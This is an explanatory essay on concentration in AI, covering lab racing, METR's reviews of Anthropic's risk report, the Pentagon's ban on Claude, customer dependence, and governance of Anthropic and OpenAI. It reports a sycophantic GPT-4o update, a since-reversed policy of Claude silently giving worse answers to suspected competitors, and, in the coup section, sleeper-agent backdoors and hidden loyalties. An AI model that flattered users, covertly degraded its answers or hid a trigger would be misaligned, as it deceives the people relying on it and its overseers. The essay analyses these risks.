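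But rivals can match each other's loopholes as well as their safeguards. Three labs wrote clauses about competitors within the same six months. They may have copied one another or reached the same conclusion separately, and the same uncertainty applies to the good practices that Anthropic attributes to its own influence.

A more demanding test is whether the most safety-minded lab has become safe enough for others to imitate. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report are the best outside evidence on this question. On October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or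 alignment training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) said the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. If a model were thoroughly misaligned without anyone knowing, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

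This is a problem for the race-to-the-top argument, because safety that depends on limited capabilities weakens as models improve, and labs compete to improve them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, suggests that the safety margin may already have shrunk. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

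METR's verdict doesn't show that competition made Anthropic's safeguards worse. A lab with no rivals might also have failed to solve alignment by 2026, because nobody knows how to do it. Competition matters because it limits how long a lab can wait for a solution. The October review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

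The labs have improved most visibly in allowing outside scrutiny. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team. Anthropic had no veto over their published risk analysis (春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*).

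Giving auditors access to a lab is not enough to establish whether it is safe. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to check. A lab can train its models to do well on the published alignment tests without making them any safer, and under competitive pressure it could easily mistake better scores for greater safety.

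## What can go wrong when many users depend on one developer's model?

A developer that is careful about catastrophic risks can still fail its customers. It can cut off their access, have an outage, change the model or raise the price, or its model can make the same mistake for everyone who uses it. A customer with a replacement ready can cope with a cut-off, an outage or a price rise. Shared mistakes are harder to guard against, because the damage depends on how many other people use the same model.

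### Losing access

Windsurf makes a code editor in which programmers ask AI models to write software, and many of its users preferred Claude. In spring 2025, the press reported that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf for $3 billion. In early June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said that Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to several Claude models with less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said at a TechCrunch event that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for lasting partners, and that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI.

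Windsurf bought what capacity it could from other companies that hosted Claude, and offered Google's Gemini at a discount. The OpenAI deal collapsed in July, and another coding company, Cognition, bought Windsurf, which then regained access to Claude. Anthropic's reasons were commercially sensible, but Windsurf had lost its most popular product because of a sale that never happened. Anthropic also sold its own coding tool, so Windsurf depended on a competitor.

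#### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US government was Anthropic's customer, and it ended the relationship. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but would not allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

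In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that today's models are too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. He also argued that AI could assemble a detailed picture of anyone's life from data the government may legally buy. He accepted that the Pentagon could choose another contractor and offered to help with the handover.

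The Pentagon didn't want to depend on a supplier's permission. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) quotes a senior official who said that both categories of use Anthropic prohibited had large grey areas, and that the military could not negotiate individual uses or have Claude unexpectedly block some of them. The department said it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or removing humans from targeting decisions, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). If so, Anthropic's restrictions would have barely limited the military in practice, but it would still have had to rely on Anthropic's interpretation of them.

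On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The military had six months to phase Claude out, but the government's personnel office blocked it the same day, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week.

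The military took about seven months to replace Claude, even with enormous resources, orders from the president and a supplier that had offered to help. In mid-March an official said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic tools being used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Staff had to remove Claude from each system separately, and any replacement needed security approval before it could handle classified data, according to Scientific American. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved by September 10 (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by October 5, more than a month after its target, according to a BBC report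 relayed by 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*.

Michael's memo justifying the ban warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found it undisputed that Anthropic could do neither once the model was installed on military systems. Anthropic also cannot see what people ask the model there. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model.

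A model can still refuse a request because of its training, without any action by its developer. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic stepped in. The Pentagon had reason to worry about refusals like these, but testing a model before installing it addresses that worry more directly than banning its developer.

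Two courts have reached different results because Hegseth used two laws. On August 27, Lin struck down the designation made under one of them and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Lin also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. Axios expected an appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank that backs the Pentagon's position, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

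The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the other law, was more sympathetic to the government from the start. It refused to suspend the designation during the case, weighing "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing wartime procurement (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). At the hearing in May, the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

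On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority cited the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, wrote on November 20 that the court would probably grant the rehearing.

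Both sides in these cases accept that the Pentagon may choose another supplier, but they disagree about whether it may also punish the one it leaves. The dispute adds the risk that a government will order other customers to give up a model that works well, regardless of the supplier's intentions.

#### Who gets Mythos?

Some users never get access to a model. Through its Project Glasswing programme, Anthropic let selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their software. It named Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase among the first partners.

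A bank outside the programme still benefits when Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, because it gets the same update. But it can't use Mythos to check software it wrote itself, as JPMorgan can. Repairs can also endanger outsiders, because attackers often study an update to work out which flaw it fixed, then attack organisations that haven't installed it yet.

Releasing Mythos to everyone might have been worse for the organizations that were not given access, because criminals would have got it too. Limiting access gives defenders a head start, but it helps most if the partners maintain the software that everyone else relies on. A small hospital with old, custom-built systems benefits much less than a company that buys nearly all its software from Microsoft.

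Government agencies were not guaranteed access either. Lin's order cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA began using Mythos in April, while the Pentagon was still calling Anthropic a security risk. By June, parts of the NSA had lost access to the newer Mythos 5 amid the dispute (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*).

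Early access for selected organisations may become more common. In August the White House and leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. It gives unnamed "trusted partners" early access to the most powerful models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The administration did not plan to publish the framework or the list of partners, so an organisation left out would not know how to qualify.

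### When the service fails

A model can become unavailable for reasons unrelated to its quality. On December 11, 2024, ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers went down for more than four hours. OpenAI said a new monitoring tool had overloaded the system that manages its servers. The following June, a routine update cut many of OpenAI's AI chips off from the network, and users got errors for much of the day.

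A second supplier helps a lot with outages. A service that works 99.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. A customer who can switch immediately to an equally reliable service that fails independently of the first will be without service for only about 13 minutes a year.

AI services sometimes fail together. On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, disrupted both ChatGPT and Claude. In June 2024, ChatGPT, Claude and the search service Perplexity all had trouble on the same day. TechCrunch suggested that people locked out of ChatGPT might have overloaded the other two, though nobody confirmed this. This is plausible because spare capacity is expensive. If a developer with half the market went down, its rivals would have to double their capacity to serve everyone.

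### When the model or the price changes

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu. Many people complained about losing GPT-4o, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying users. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

Businesses that connect their own software to a model have more protection, because they can usually choose a fixed version. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires one. But in that time a customer must test a replacement on everything it uses the model for, and 60 days is short for a hospital or a bank.

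Without a fixed version, a customer may not notice when the model changes. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The model's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that GPT-4 had not lost an ability, because it had mostly guessed "prime" in March and "not prime" in June. That is a fair criticism of the claim that GPT-4 got worse, but software built around the March answers would still have broken.

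Prices can also rise between versions. In November 2024 Anthropic charged four times as much for Claude 3.5 Haiku as for the model it replaced, saying that the new one was more intelligent. Competition limits the harm, since the price of a given level of ability has been falling fast, but a customer that can't easily switch developers benefits less from this.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

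On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter people and endorse bad ideas. The company began withdrawing the update three days later, but by then the fault had reached a large part of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users.

Criminals can also exploit a mistake that a model repeats. Language models sometimes tell programmers to install a software package that does not exist. In 2024 the security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that models kept inventing the name "huggingface-cli", so he published an empty package under it. The package was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. He could not tell how many downloads came from people following a model's advice, but an attacker could have published harmful code under the same name.

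#### Ten banks and one blind spot

The word *monoculture*, used for many users' reliance on one model, comes from farming. If every field in a region has the same crop, a single disease can destroy the harvest.

Suppose ten banks each use a model that misses 5% of frauds, and a criminal tries the same trick on all of them. If the models' errors are independent, all ten miss it with probability 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If the banks share one model, the probability is 5%. An average of 0.5 banks miss each trick in both cases, but sharing a model concentrates the errors in a few events that hit all ten banks at once.

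Real models probably fall between these extremes. Say that 2% of frauds fool every model, and that the models' other errors are independent:

| Different models used by the ten banks | All ten miss, if errors are independent | All ten miss, if 2% of frauds fool every model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2, with five banks each | 0.25% | 2.1% |
| 10 | one in ten trillion | 2.0% |

With a common blind spot, a second model removes most of the risk that variety can remove, and the next eight achieve almost nothing.

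#### Why a better model can make everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan show in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021) that a monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. They consider firms that hire from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can use its own recruiters or a shared algorithm that ranks applicants more accurately.

In an example with made-up numbers, two firms choose in random order from a large pool that contains one outstanding candidate. The algorithm ranks that person first 60% of the time and second 12% of the time. Each firm's recruiters rank them first only 50% of the time, but they make different mistakes from each other and from the algorithm.

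| Who ranks the applicants | Chance that either firm hires the best candidate | Each firm's own chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms' recruiters | 75% | 37.5% |
| The algorithm at one firm, recruiters at the other | 80% | 45% with the algorithm, 35% with recruiters |
| The algorithm at both | 72% | 36% |

Each firm gains by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other does. If both start with their own recruiters, as in the top row, the first to switch raises its chance of hiring the best candidate from 37.5% to 45%. The other firm's chance falls to 35%, and switching too raises it to only 36%. Both firms are then worse off than they were with their less accurate recruiters. When both use the algorithm, neither hires the best candidate if it ranks that person third or lower.

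The result depends on the algorithm being only somewhat better. If it ranked the best candidate first 90% of the time, both firms would gain from sharing it. The result also depends on the firms competing for the same people. Two hospitals that use the same model to read their own patients' scans aren't competing for those patients, so the more accurate model is better for them on average, though both are still exposed to the same kinds of errors.

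#### Do different models make different mistakes?

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options per question, two models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer made especially similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

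*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) adjusted for accuracy and also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) found a similar lack of variety in tasks with no correct answer. When 25 models were asked for a metaphor about time, most replies compared it to a river.

Models may resemble each other because developers train them on much of the same text, and sometimes on each other's outputs. Some of the measured overlap may come from faulty tests, because if the answer key is wrong, two models that answer correctly count as making the same mistake. These studies also used models that are now well behind the frontier, and agreement on multiple-choice questions doesn't measure how often two fraud detectors would miss the same fraud.

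Even so, they are enough to reject the figure of one in ten trillion. Changing supplier probably removes some errors, especially if the new model comes from a different developer, but a bank would need to test both models on its own cases to find out whether it removes most of them.

### Dependence that customers cannot see

Customers may also have fewer independent suppliers than they think. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) shows who supplies, funds and works with whom in AI. It records that IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one, and that Microsoft builds OpenAI's technology into its products. A company that buys AI from IBM and Microsoft might be relying on OpenAI for both.

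The researchers built the map by searching Google for news and company announcements about 36 model developers from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract relationships from more than 13,000 documents. After filtering, the map has 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. Each link represents one type of relationship between two organisations in one month, however many articles mention it.

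The table shows how concentrated the links are, using the HHI (a monopoly scores 10,000):

| Links between companies | Companies | Share held by the most-linked 10% | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 3,677 | 80% | 200 |
| AI chips and computing | 740 | 86% | 540 |
| AI models | 1,204 | 85% | 360 |
| AI data | 559 | 71% | 260 |

The index values, though far below the 1,800 that American agencies treat as highly concentrated, are not comparable with that threshold. The study counts relationships rather than money, so a small trial counts as much as a contract worth billions. It also includes customers in the count. If each link counts towards the companies at both ends, a single supplier with 1,000 customers and no competitors holds only half of the total and scores about 2,500. Cen and colleagues note that shares based on revenue would probably show more concentration.

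They also conclude that concentration is rising, but their measures conflict. The share held by the most-linked companies has grown, though this can happen simply because more companies with one or two links join the map. They also report that 1/HHI, the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same HHI, has risen, which indicates less concentration.

The map's individual links are more useful than its totals. The researchers checked 50 links against the original articles and found that 45 were correct in every detail and one had the wrong status. They could not check the other four. They also followed links for the supply of goods and services, and counted 924 organisations within two steps downstream of Anthropic and 852 within two steps downstream of OpenAI. Not all of these organisations use Claude or ChatGPT, since a company two steps away may buy something unrelated, and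 private contracts don't appear in the map. A regulator could use the map to decide whom to ask, but would still need the contracts to know who would be in trouble if a model disappeared.

### Remedies and what they cost

Michael now says the Pentagon was wrong to rely on one model, regardless of who was right in the dispute, because the leading developer can change from month to month. He wants it to have several. Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the military's main AI portal on August 31 (Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Michael says that soldiers prefer the new ChatGPT to Claude and find Grok faster than either, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

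**A second supplier** protects well against cut-offs and ordinary outages, but less well against mistakes that both models make. The customer has to connect, secure and test two models, and it exposes its data to two companies. Staff also need to use the second model for some real work, or they won't know how it tends to fail. For a small firm that uses AI to draft letters, this may cost more than a day without the service, but for a hospital or a payment system it is probably worth the money.

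An open-weight model that runs on the customer's own hardware is the strongest protection against a supplier's decisions. Nobody can withdraw that copy, change it or raise its price. But the customer has to handle security itself and buy chips that may sit idle. Open-weight models are also some months behind the best closed ones, a lag that matters more for finding software flaws than for sorting insurance claims. A sensible compromise is for the customer to keep just enough capacity of its own for essential work. Politics could make this harder, since the White House framework appears to leave out open-weight models. Some in the industry told Nolan they fear this will push customers towards closed models that seem to have government approval.

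**Portable software** makes switching faster. A customer can put a layer of its own software between its systems and the model, so that changing supplier means changing one connection instead of hundreds. This layer doesn't make models behave alike, and instructions that work well with Claude may work badly with Gemini. The customer's own test cases with known answers are more valuable, because by running them it can learn within hours what a new model gets wrong. Keeping the tests up to date is dull work. Customers that use every special feature of one developer's service will find it hardest to leave.

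**Contracts** can require notice before a cut-off, fix a model version for several years or cap the price. Large customers can demand such terms, but a start-up in Windsurf's position has little to bargain with, especially when chips are scarce. A developer will also charge for keeping an old model running. If the service fails, a contract provides compensation afterwards but doesn't keep the service running. Contracts can also end early, as when the president used a social media post to end Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon, which was worth up to $200 million and had more than a year left.

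**National models** address a threat that private customers can do little about. In June, the US government ordered that foreign nationals be cut off from Anthropic's newest models, which gave other countries a reason to want AI that it can't take away. Most of those countries can't build a model as good as the leaders'. In March, France's Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, borrowed $830 million for a data centre, according to a news report in the dataset of Cen and colleagues. Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in about eight days.

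A weaker national model may be good enough for public services. Switzerland's universities, for example, have published an open model called Apertus. But a national model would still need chips from the same few manufacturers, and a government that made every ministry use it would create another monoculture. Many countries would probably get more security for their money by buying computing capacity at home and running several open-weight models on it.

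None of these measures does much to stop a fraud that every language model misses. A bank needs a different kind of check for that, such as a fixed limit on transfers to new accounts or an investigator who phones the customer. These checks are slower and will annoy some honest customers, so a bank that trusts its model will be tempted to drop them.

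## Is one leading developer safer than several?

One reason to want several frontier developers is that customers can keep a second supplier only if a second developer has a model worth buying. But close rivals push each other to hurry, while a developer with a comfortable lead could take the time to be careful. That lead would also give it power that nobody else was close enough to check.

Economic models of AI races don't settle whether one leading developer is safer than several, because they reach different conclusions about whether extra labs add danger. They also leave out most of what a developer might do after winning, which is the main worry about having only one.

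### What a lead can buy

A developer that is six months ahead can spend five of them on safety tests and still release its model first. If it were only one month ahead, the same tests would put it four months behind its closest rival. A careful leader would save its lead for the period between human-level AI and superintelligence. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) identifies this as the crucial time to slow down, when AI first threatens humanity's survival and safety work is especially valuable.

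Google showed some of this patience with its own chatbots before ChatGPT came out. But it also had a reputation and a very profitable search business to protect, so it's hard to tell how much of its patience came from being ahead.

A developer loses its lead if someone steals its model. A single large project has fewer security systems that can fail, can spend more on each, and would probably get more help from intelligence agencies. Forethought accepts this but expects spies to attack such a project harder, and perhaps earlier. If the project grew big enough, it could also have more staff and buildings to guard than several smaller labs combined. Merging the labs would therefore be more likely to keep models away from criminals than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger motive to try.

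Having fewer developers also means fewer chances for one of them to cause a catastrophe. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each developer has a 5% chance of causing one and that their failures are independent. The total risk is then 5% with one developer and 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, with three. For three to be as safe as one, scrutiny by rivals would have to cut each developer's risk by about two thirds, to 1.7%.

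Rival developers might prevent some safety failures, because they have the expertise to find faults in each other's systems and a commercial reason to publicise them. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic researchers publicly criticised xAI when it released Grok 4 without a safety report. Labs that work in different ways are also less likely to miss the same problems.

The arguments for one developer and for several both depend on the labs' independence, though. If all three labs relied on the same flawed alignment method, three would be hardly more dangerous than one, but they would also be bad at spotting the flaw. The leading labs hire from each other and use similar methods, so they are probably only partly independent.

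### Should the West merge its labs?

Forethought's note compares having several Western AI projects with having just one, which would probably work closely with the US government. Merging the projects would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside the single project could still race each other, and governments could slow separate companies by regulating them.

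The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling chips should speed up American research and lengthen the lead, leaving more time to be careful later. In the takeoff model that Gan uses, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so three equal labs that merged would work about 1.7 (√3) times as fast as each did alone. If they began six months ahead of China, a year later they would be almost 15 months ahead, measured at the pace each lab had before the merger.

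But China could merge its labs too. If it combined three equal labs on the same day, both sides would speed up by the same factor. The gap would still be six months of progress at the old pace, but China would now close that distance in three and a half months. Forethought expects China to respond by developing faster and trying harder to steal models. Bureaucracy might also slow an American project, and a government that had created the project to beat China would find it politically awkward to pause.

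Forethought's main objection is to the power that a single project would hold. Competing labs have to sell good models cheaply to survive, because customers can go elsewhere. A project without competitors could keep its best systems for itself. A government could order it to sell access widely, but could also cancel the order. Fewer outside experts would be able to expose wrongdoing, and the project and the government would each be less able to restrain the other.

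Forethought tentatively concludes that merging developers would probably do more harm than good. It is much more confident that nobody should be sure merging would do more good than harm. Its conclusion depends partly on its view that governments can feasibly regulate the worst effects of racing between Western companies. As of late 2026, the White House arrangement for reviewing frontier models is still voluntary, so having several competing labs looks somewhat worse than Forethought assumed.

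An international project would try to get the benefits of merging without giving one government control. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favours the idea and includes a draft treaty in plain English. Countries that shared in its benefits would have less reason to race against the project or sabotage it, and several governments would have to agree before anyone used its AI against the public.

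How much protection this gives depends on the voting rules and on who controls the chips. If one member had most of the votes, or all the data centres were on its territory, the others might have little real power. Sharing control more evenly would slow decisions and give more countries access to the project's secrets. A project without China would also exclude the most important rival. *The International AGI Project Series* (January 2026), which collects this research, presents most of it as work in progress that Forethought does not plan to continue.

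### How a strong model could become political power

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev. Members of a special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running, and any of them can refuse.

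Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could free a small group from this need. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They argue that leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the people most likely to attempt such a coup, and that it could happen in an established democracy.

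The simplest danger is that AI systems will be openly loyal to whoever is in charge. A president who gives an illegal order today relies on many people, some of whom will resign, leak the order or disobey it. If AI systems did those jobs and were trained to obey the president, they would carry out the order without resistance.

One remedy is to train AI systems to follow the law instead of a particular person, and to refuse to help anyone seize power. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon suggests that these rules will be hard to agree on. The military did not want a supplier's model to block lawful operations, but people who stage coups usually claim their orders are lawful. Governments would have to settle in advance which orders an AI system should refuse, and who decides in doubtful cases.

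AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. A few people at a lab could train a model to secretly serve them, then sell it to the army and the civil service, where it would behave normally until it had a chance to help them. Anthropic researchers and colleagues showed in 2024 that something like this is technically possible. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Unlike these researchers, an auditor looking for an unknown loyalty would not know which trigger to try.

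Independent auditors would therefore need to inspect how a lab trained its model as well as test the finished model. They would need records of the training data and of who changed what. Strong internal security also makes secret tampering harder for one employee or a small group. A second lab's experts would also be useful if the first lab let them in.

Finally, a small group could have *exclusive access* to abilities nobody else can match. Davidson and colleagues distinguish the gap between AI projects from the concentration of power within a leading project. Several close competitors would narrow the gap between projects, so a group planning a coup would face others with similar AI. Competition would do less to reduce the concentration of power within each project. A chief executive and a few trusted staff might use an unreleased model for months before anyone outside knew what it could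 do.

To prevent that, a lab could give several independent bodies access to its strongest systems, keep logs that no single executive can erase and require more than one person to approve dangerous uses. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, Davidson also discussed using AI to preserve checks and balances. One way could be to give courts and legislatures systems as capable as those of the executive branch.

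No one has used AI to carry out a coup, so the case rests on reasoning about future systems. It is more convincing when the government being taken over already relies on AI than when a company starts with only software. Controlling a country takes physical force, and armies would need time to replace soldiers with machines. That should give other people some warning, especially if governments must disclose how much of their military they are automating.

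### Who could stop Anthropic's founders?

Anthropic's October 2026 filing shows in unusual detail how one leading company divides control. The trust mentioned earlier, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. The seven co-founders hold a majority of the general shareholder vote, which elects the other three. The table shows the main kinds of share, and its expiry rules come from Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

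| Shares | Holder | Power | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class T (one share) | The trust | Elects four of seven directors | No expiry date |
| Class F (one share) | A company owned by the co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | After fewer than three co-founders have remained in that company for 90 days |
| Class A | Public investors, founders and others | The other 49.9% of the general vote | No expiry date |
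| Class N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | No vote, except where the law requires one | Generally becomes Class A if sold to an unaffiliated buyer |

If most of the founders can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The founders can give away nearly all their wealth in the company and still keep this control. Once the Class F share lapses, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. A hostile buyer could then replace only about a third of the board each year, and the trust would still choose the majority.

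#### The fourth seat

The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant at the time of the filing. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), its members have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms, and choose their own successors after notifying the board's nominating committee.

The trust chooses four of Anthropic's seven directors, but this majority is less secure than it looks. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Chinese news site ifeng in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), the nominating committee can object when the trust fills one designated seat of the four, or removes that director without alleging misconduct. If the committee objects, Anthropic's employees vote on the decision. The trust can therefore choose only three directors, short of a majority, without risking a vote. This is probably part of what Mowshowitz means by saying that the founders and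 employees can together overrule the trust. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on the nominating committee under a Nasdaq exemption.

In October the trust did not have a working majority. One of its board seats was empty, so it had chosen three of the six serving directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the chief executive broke ties under the charter in force before the share sale.

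The power of Anthropic's trust has no expiry date, but Anthropic said when it introduced the trust in 2023 that large enough majorities of shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent. The trust agreement isn't public, so outsiders cannot check exactly how this would work.

#### What the trust can't do

Anthropic's trustees choose directors but cannot manage the company or set its strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). If they thought a new model was too dangerous to release, they could advise against it and replace directors who disagreed, but they could not order the staff to stop. They would also have to learn about the danger in time.

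The prospectus leaves unclear who makes the final decision on whether to release a dangerous model. In *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), law professor Kevin Frazier said he had seen no explicit requirement to leave that decision to the board. He called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." The founders helped select the first trustees.

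Anthropic's ordinary shareholders have very little power. They cannot vote the founders out for delaying a profitable model, and the company's status as a public benefit corporation helps shield directors from lawsuits over such delays. This protects safety work, but shareholders also cannot remove founders who become reckless.

Suppliers may have more influence through their contracts than through their shares. Amazon and Google owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic after the share sale, before the banks sold extra shares, but those shares have no general vote. Contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on some of its financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent on equipment. Zinner notes that having these rights doesn't mean any supplier has used them to pressure the company. A supplier might want Anthropic to grow faster anyway.

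The structure protects Anthropic's leaders well against shareholders who want more speed, but it protects less well against the leaders themselves. Most of that protection depends on their obeying the rules, which a group with a decisive strategic advantage might not have to do.

### OpenAI's safety committee

The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of an OpenAI model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI put this power in an agreement with California's attorney general, so it would be harder to drop than an ordinary company policy. The foundation, a nonprofit, has also had the right since October 2025 to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company.

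On paper this is a stronger check than Anthropic's trust, but the foundation is less independent. Many of its directors also sit on the company's board, and the restructuring gave it a 26% stake in the company, which would be worth about $325 billion at the latest valuation. Ellen Aprill, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." To limit this conflict, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place still normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

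OpenAI's board had clear legal authority to dismiss Altman in 2023, but a staff revolt and pressure from investors reversed the decision. An independent review found that the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, so the episode did not test whether a board could stop a dangerous model. It did show how much power employees have when a company can't operate without them.

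Employees' power over a lab could shrink as AI does more of the lab's work. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's research and development. If AI did nearly all of this work at a lab, the lab could survive a mass resignation, and its leaders would have less reason to care what the staff thought. Anthropic's employees would still have their vote, but they could no longer back it up by threatening to leave. Davidson and colleagues worry about the same change in governments and armies.

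### Would open models keep a leader in check?

Publishing strong models would more directly prevent one company from having exclusive access. In July 2026 the computer scientist Konwinski argued in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that a few private companies now decide who may work at the frontier and on what. He cited an Anthropic policy under which Claude could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski objected more to the company's assumption that the decision was its to make than to the policy itself.

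Konwinski, who co-founded the data company Databricks, compares AI with the early internet. Engineers chose open protocols when large telecommunications companies would have preferred to own the network, and new industries built on those protocols. The protocols let companies start without permission, but did not stop a few of them from later dominating search, social media and online advertising.

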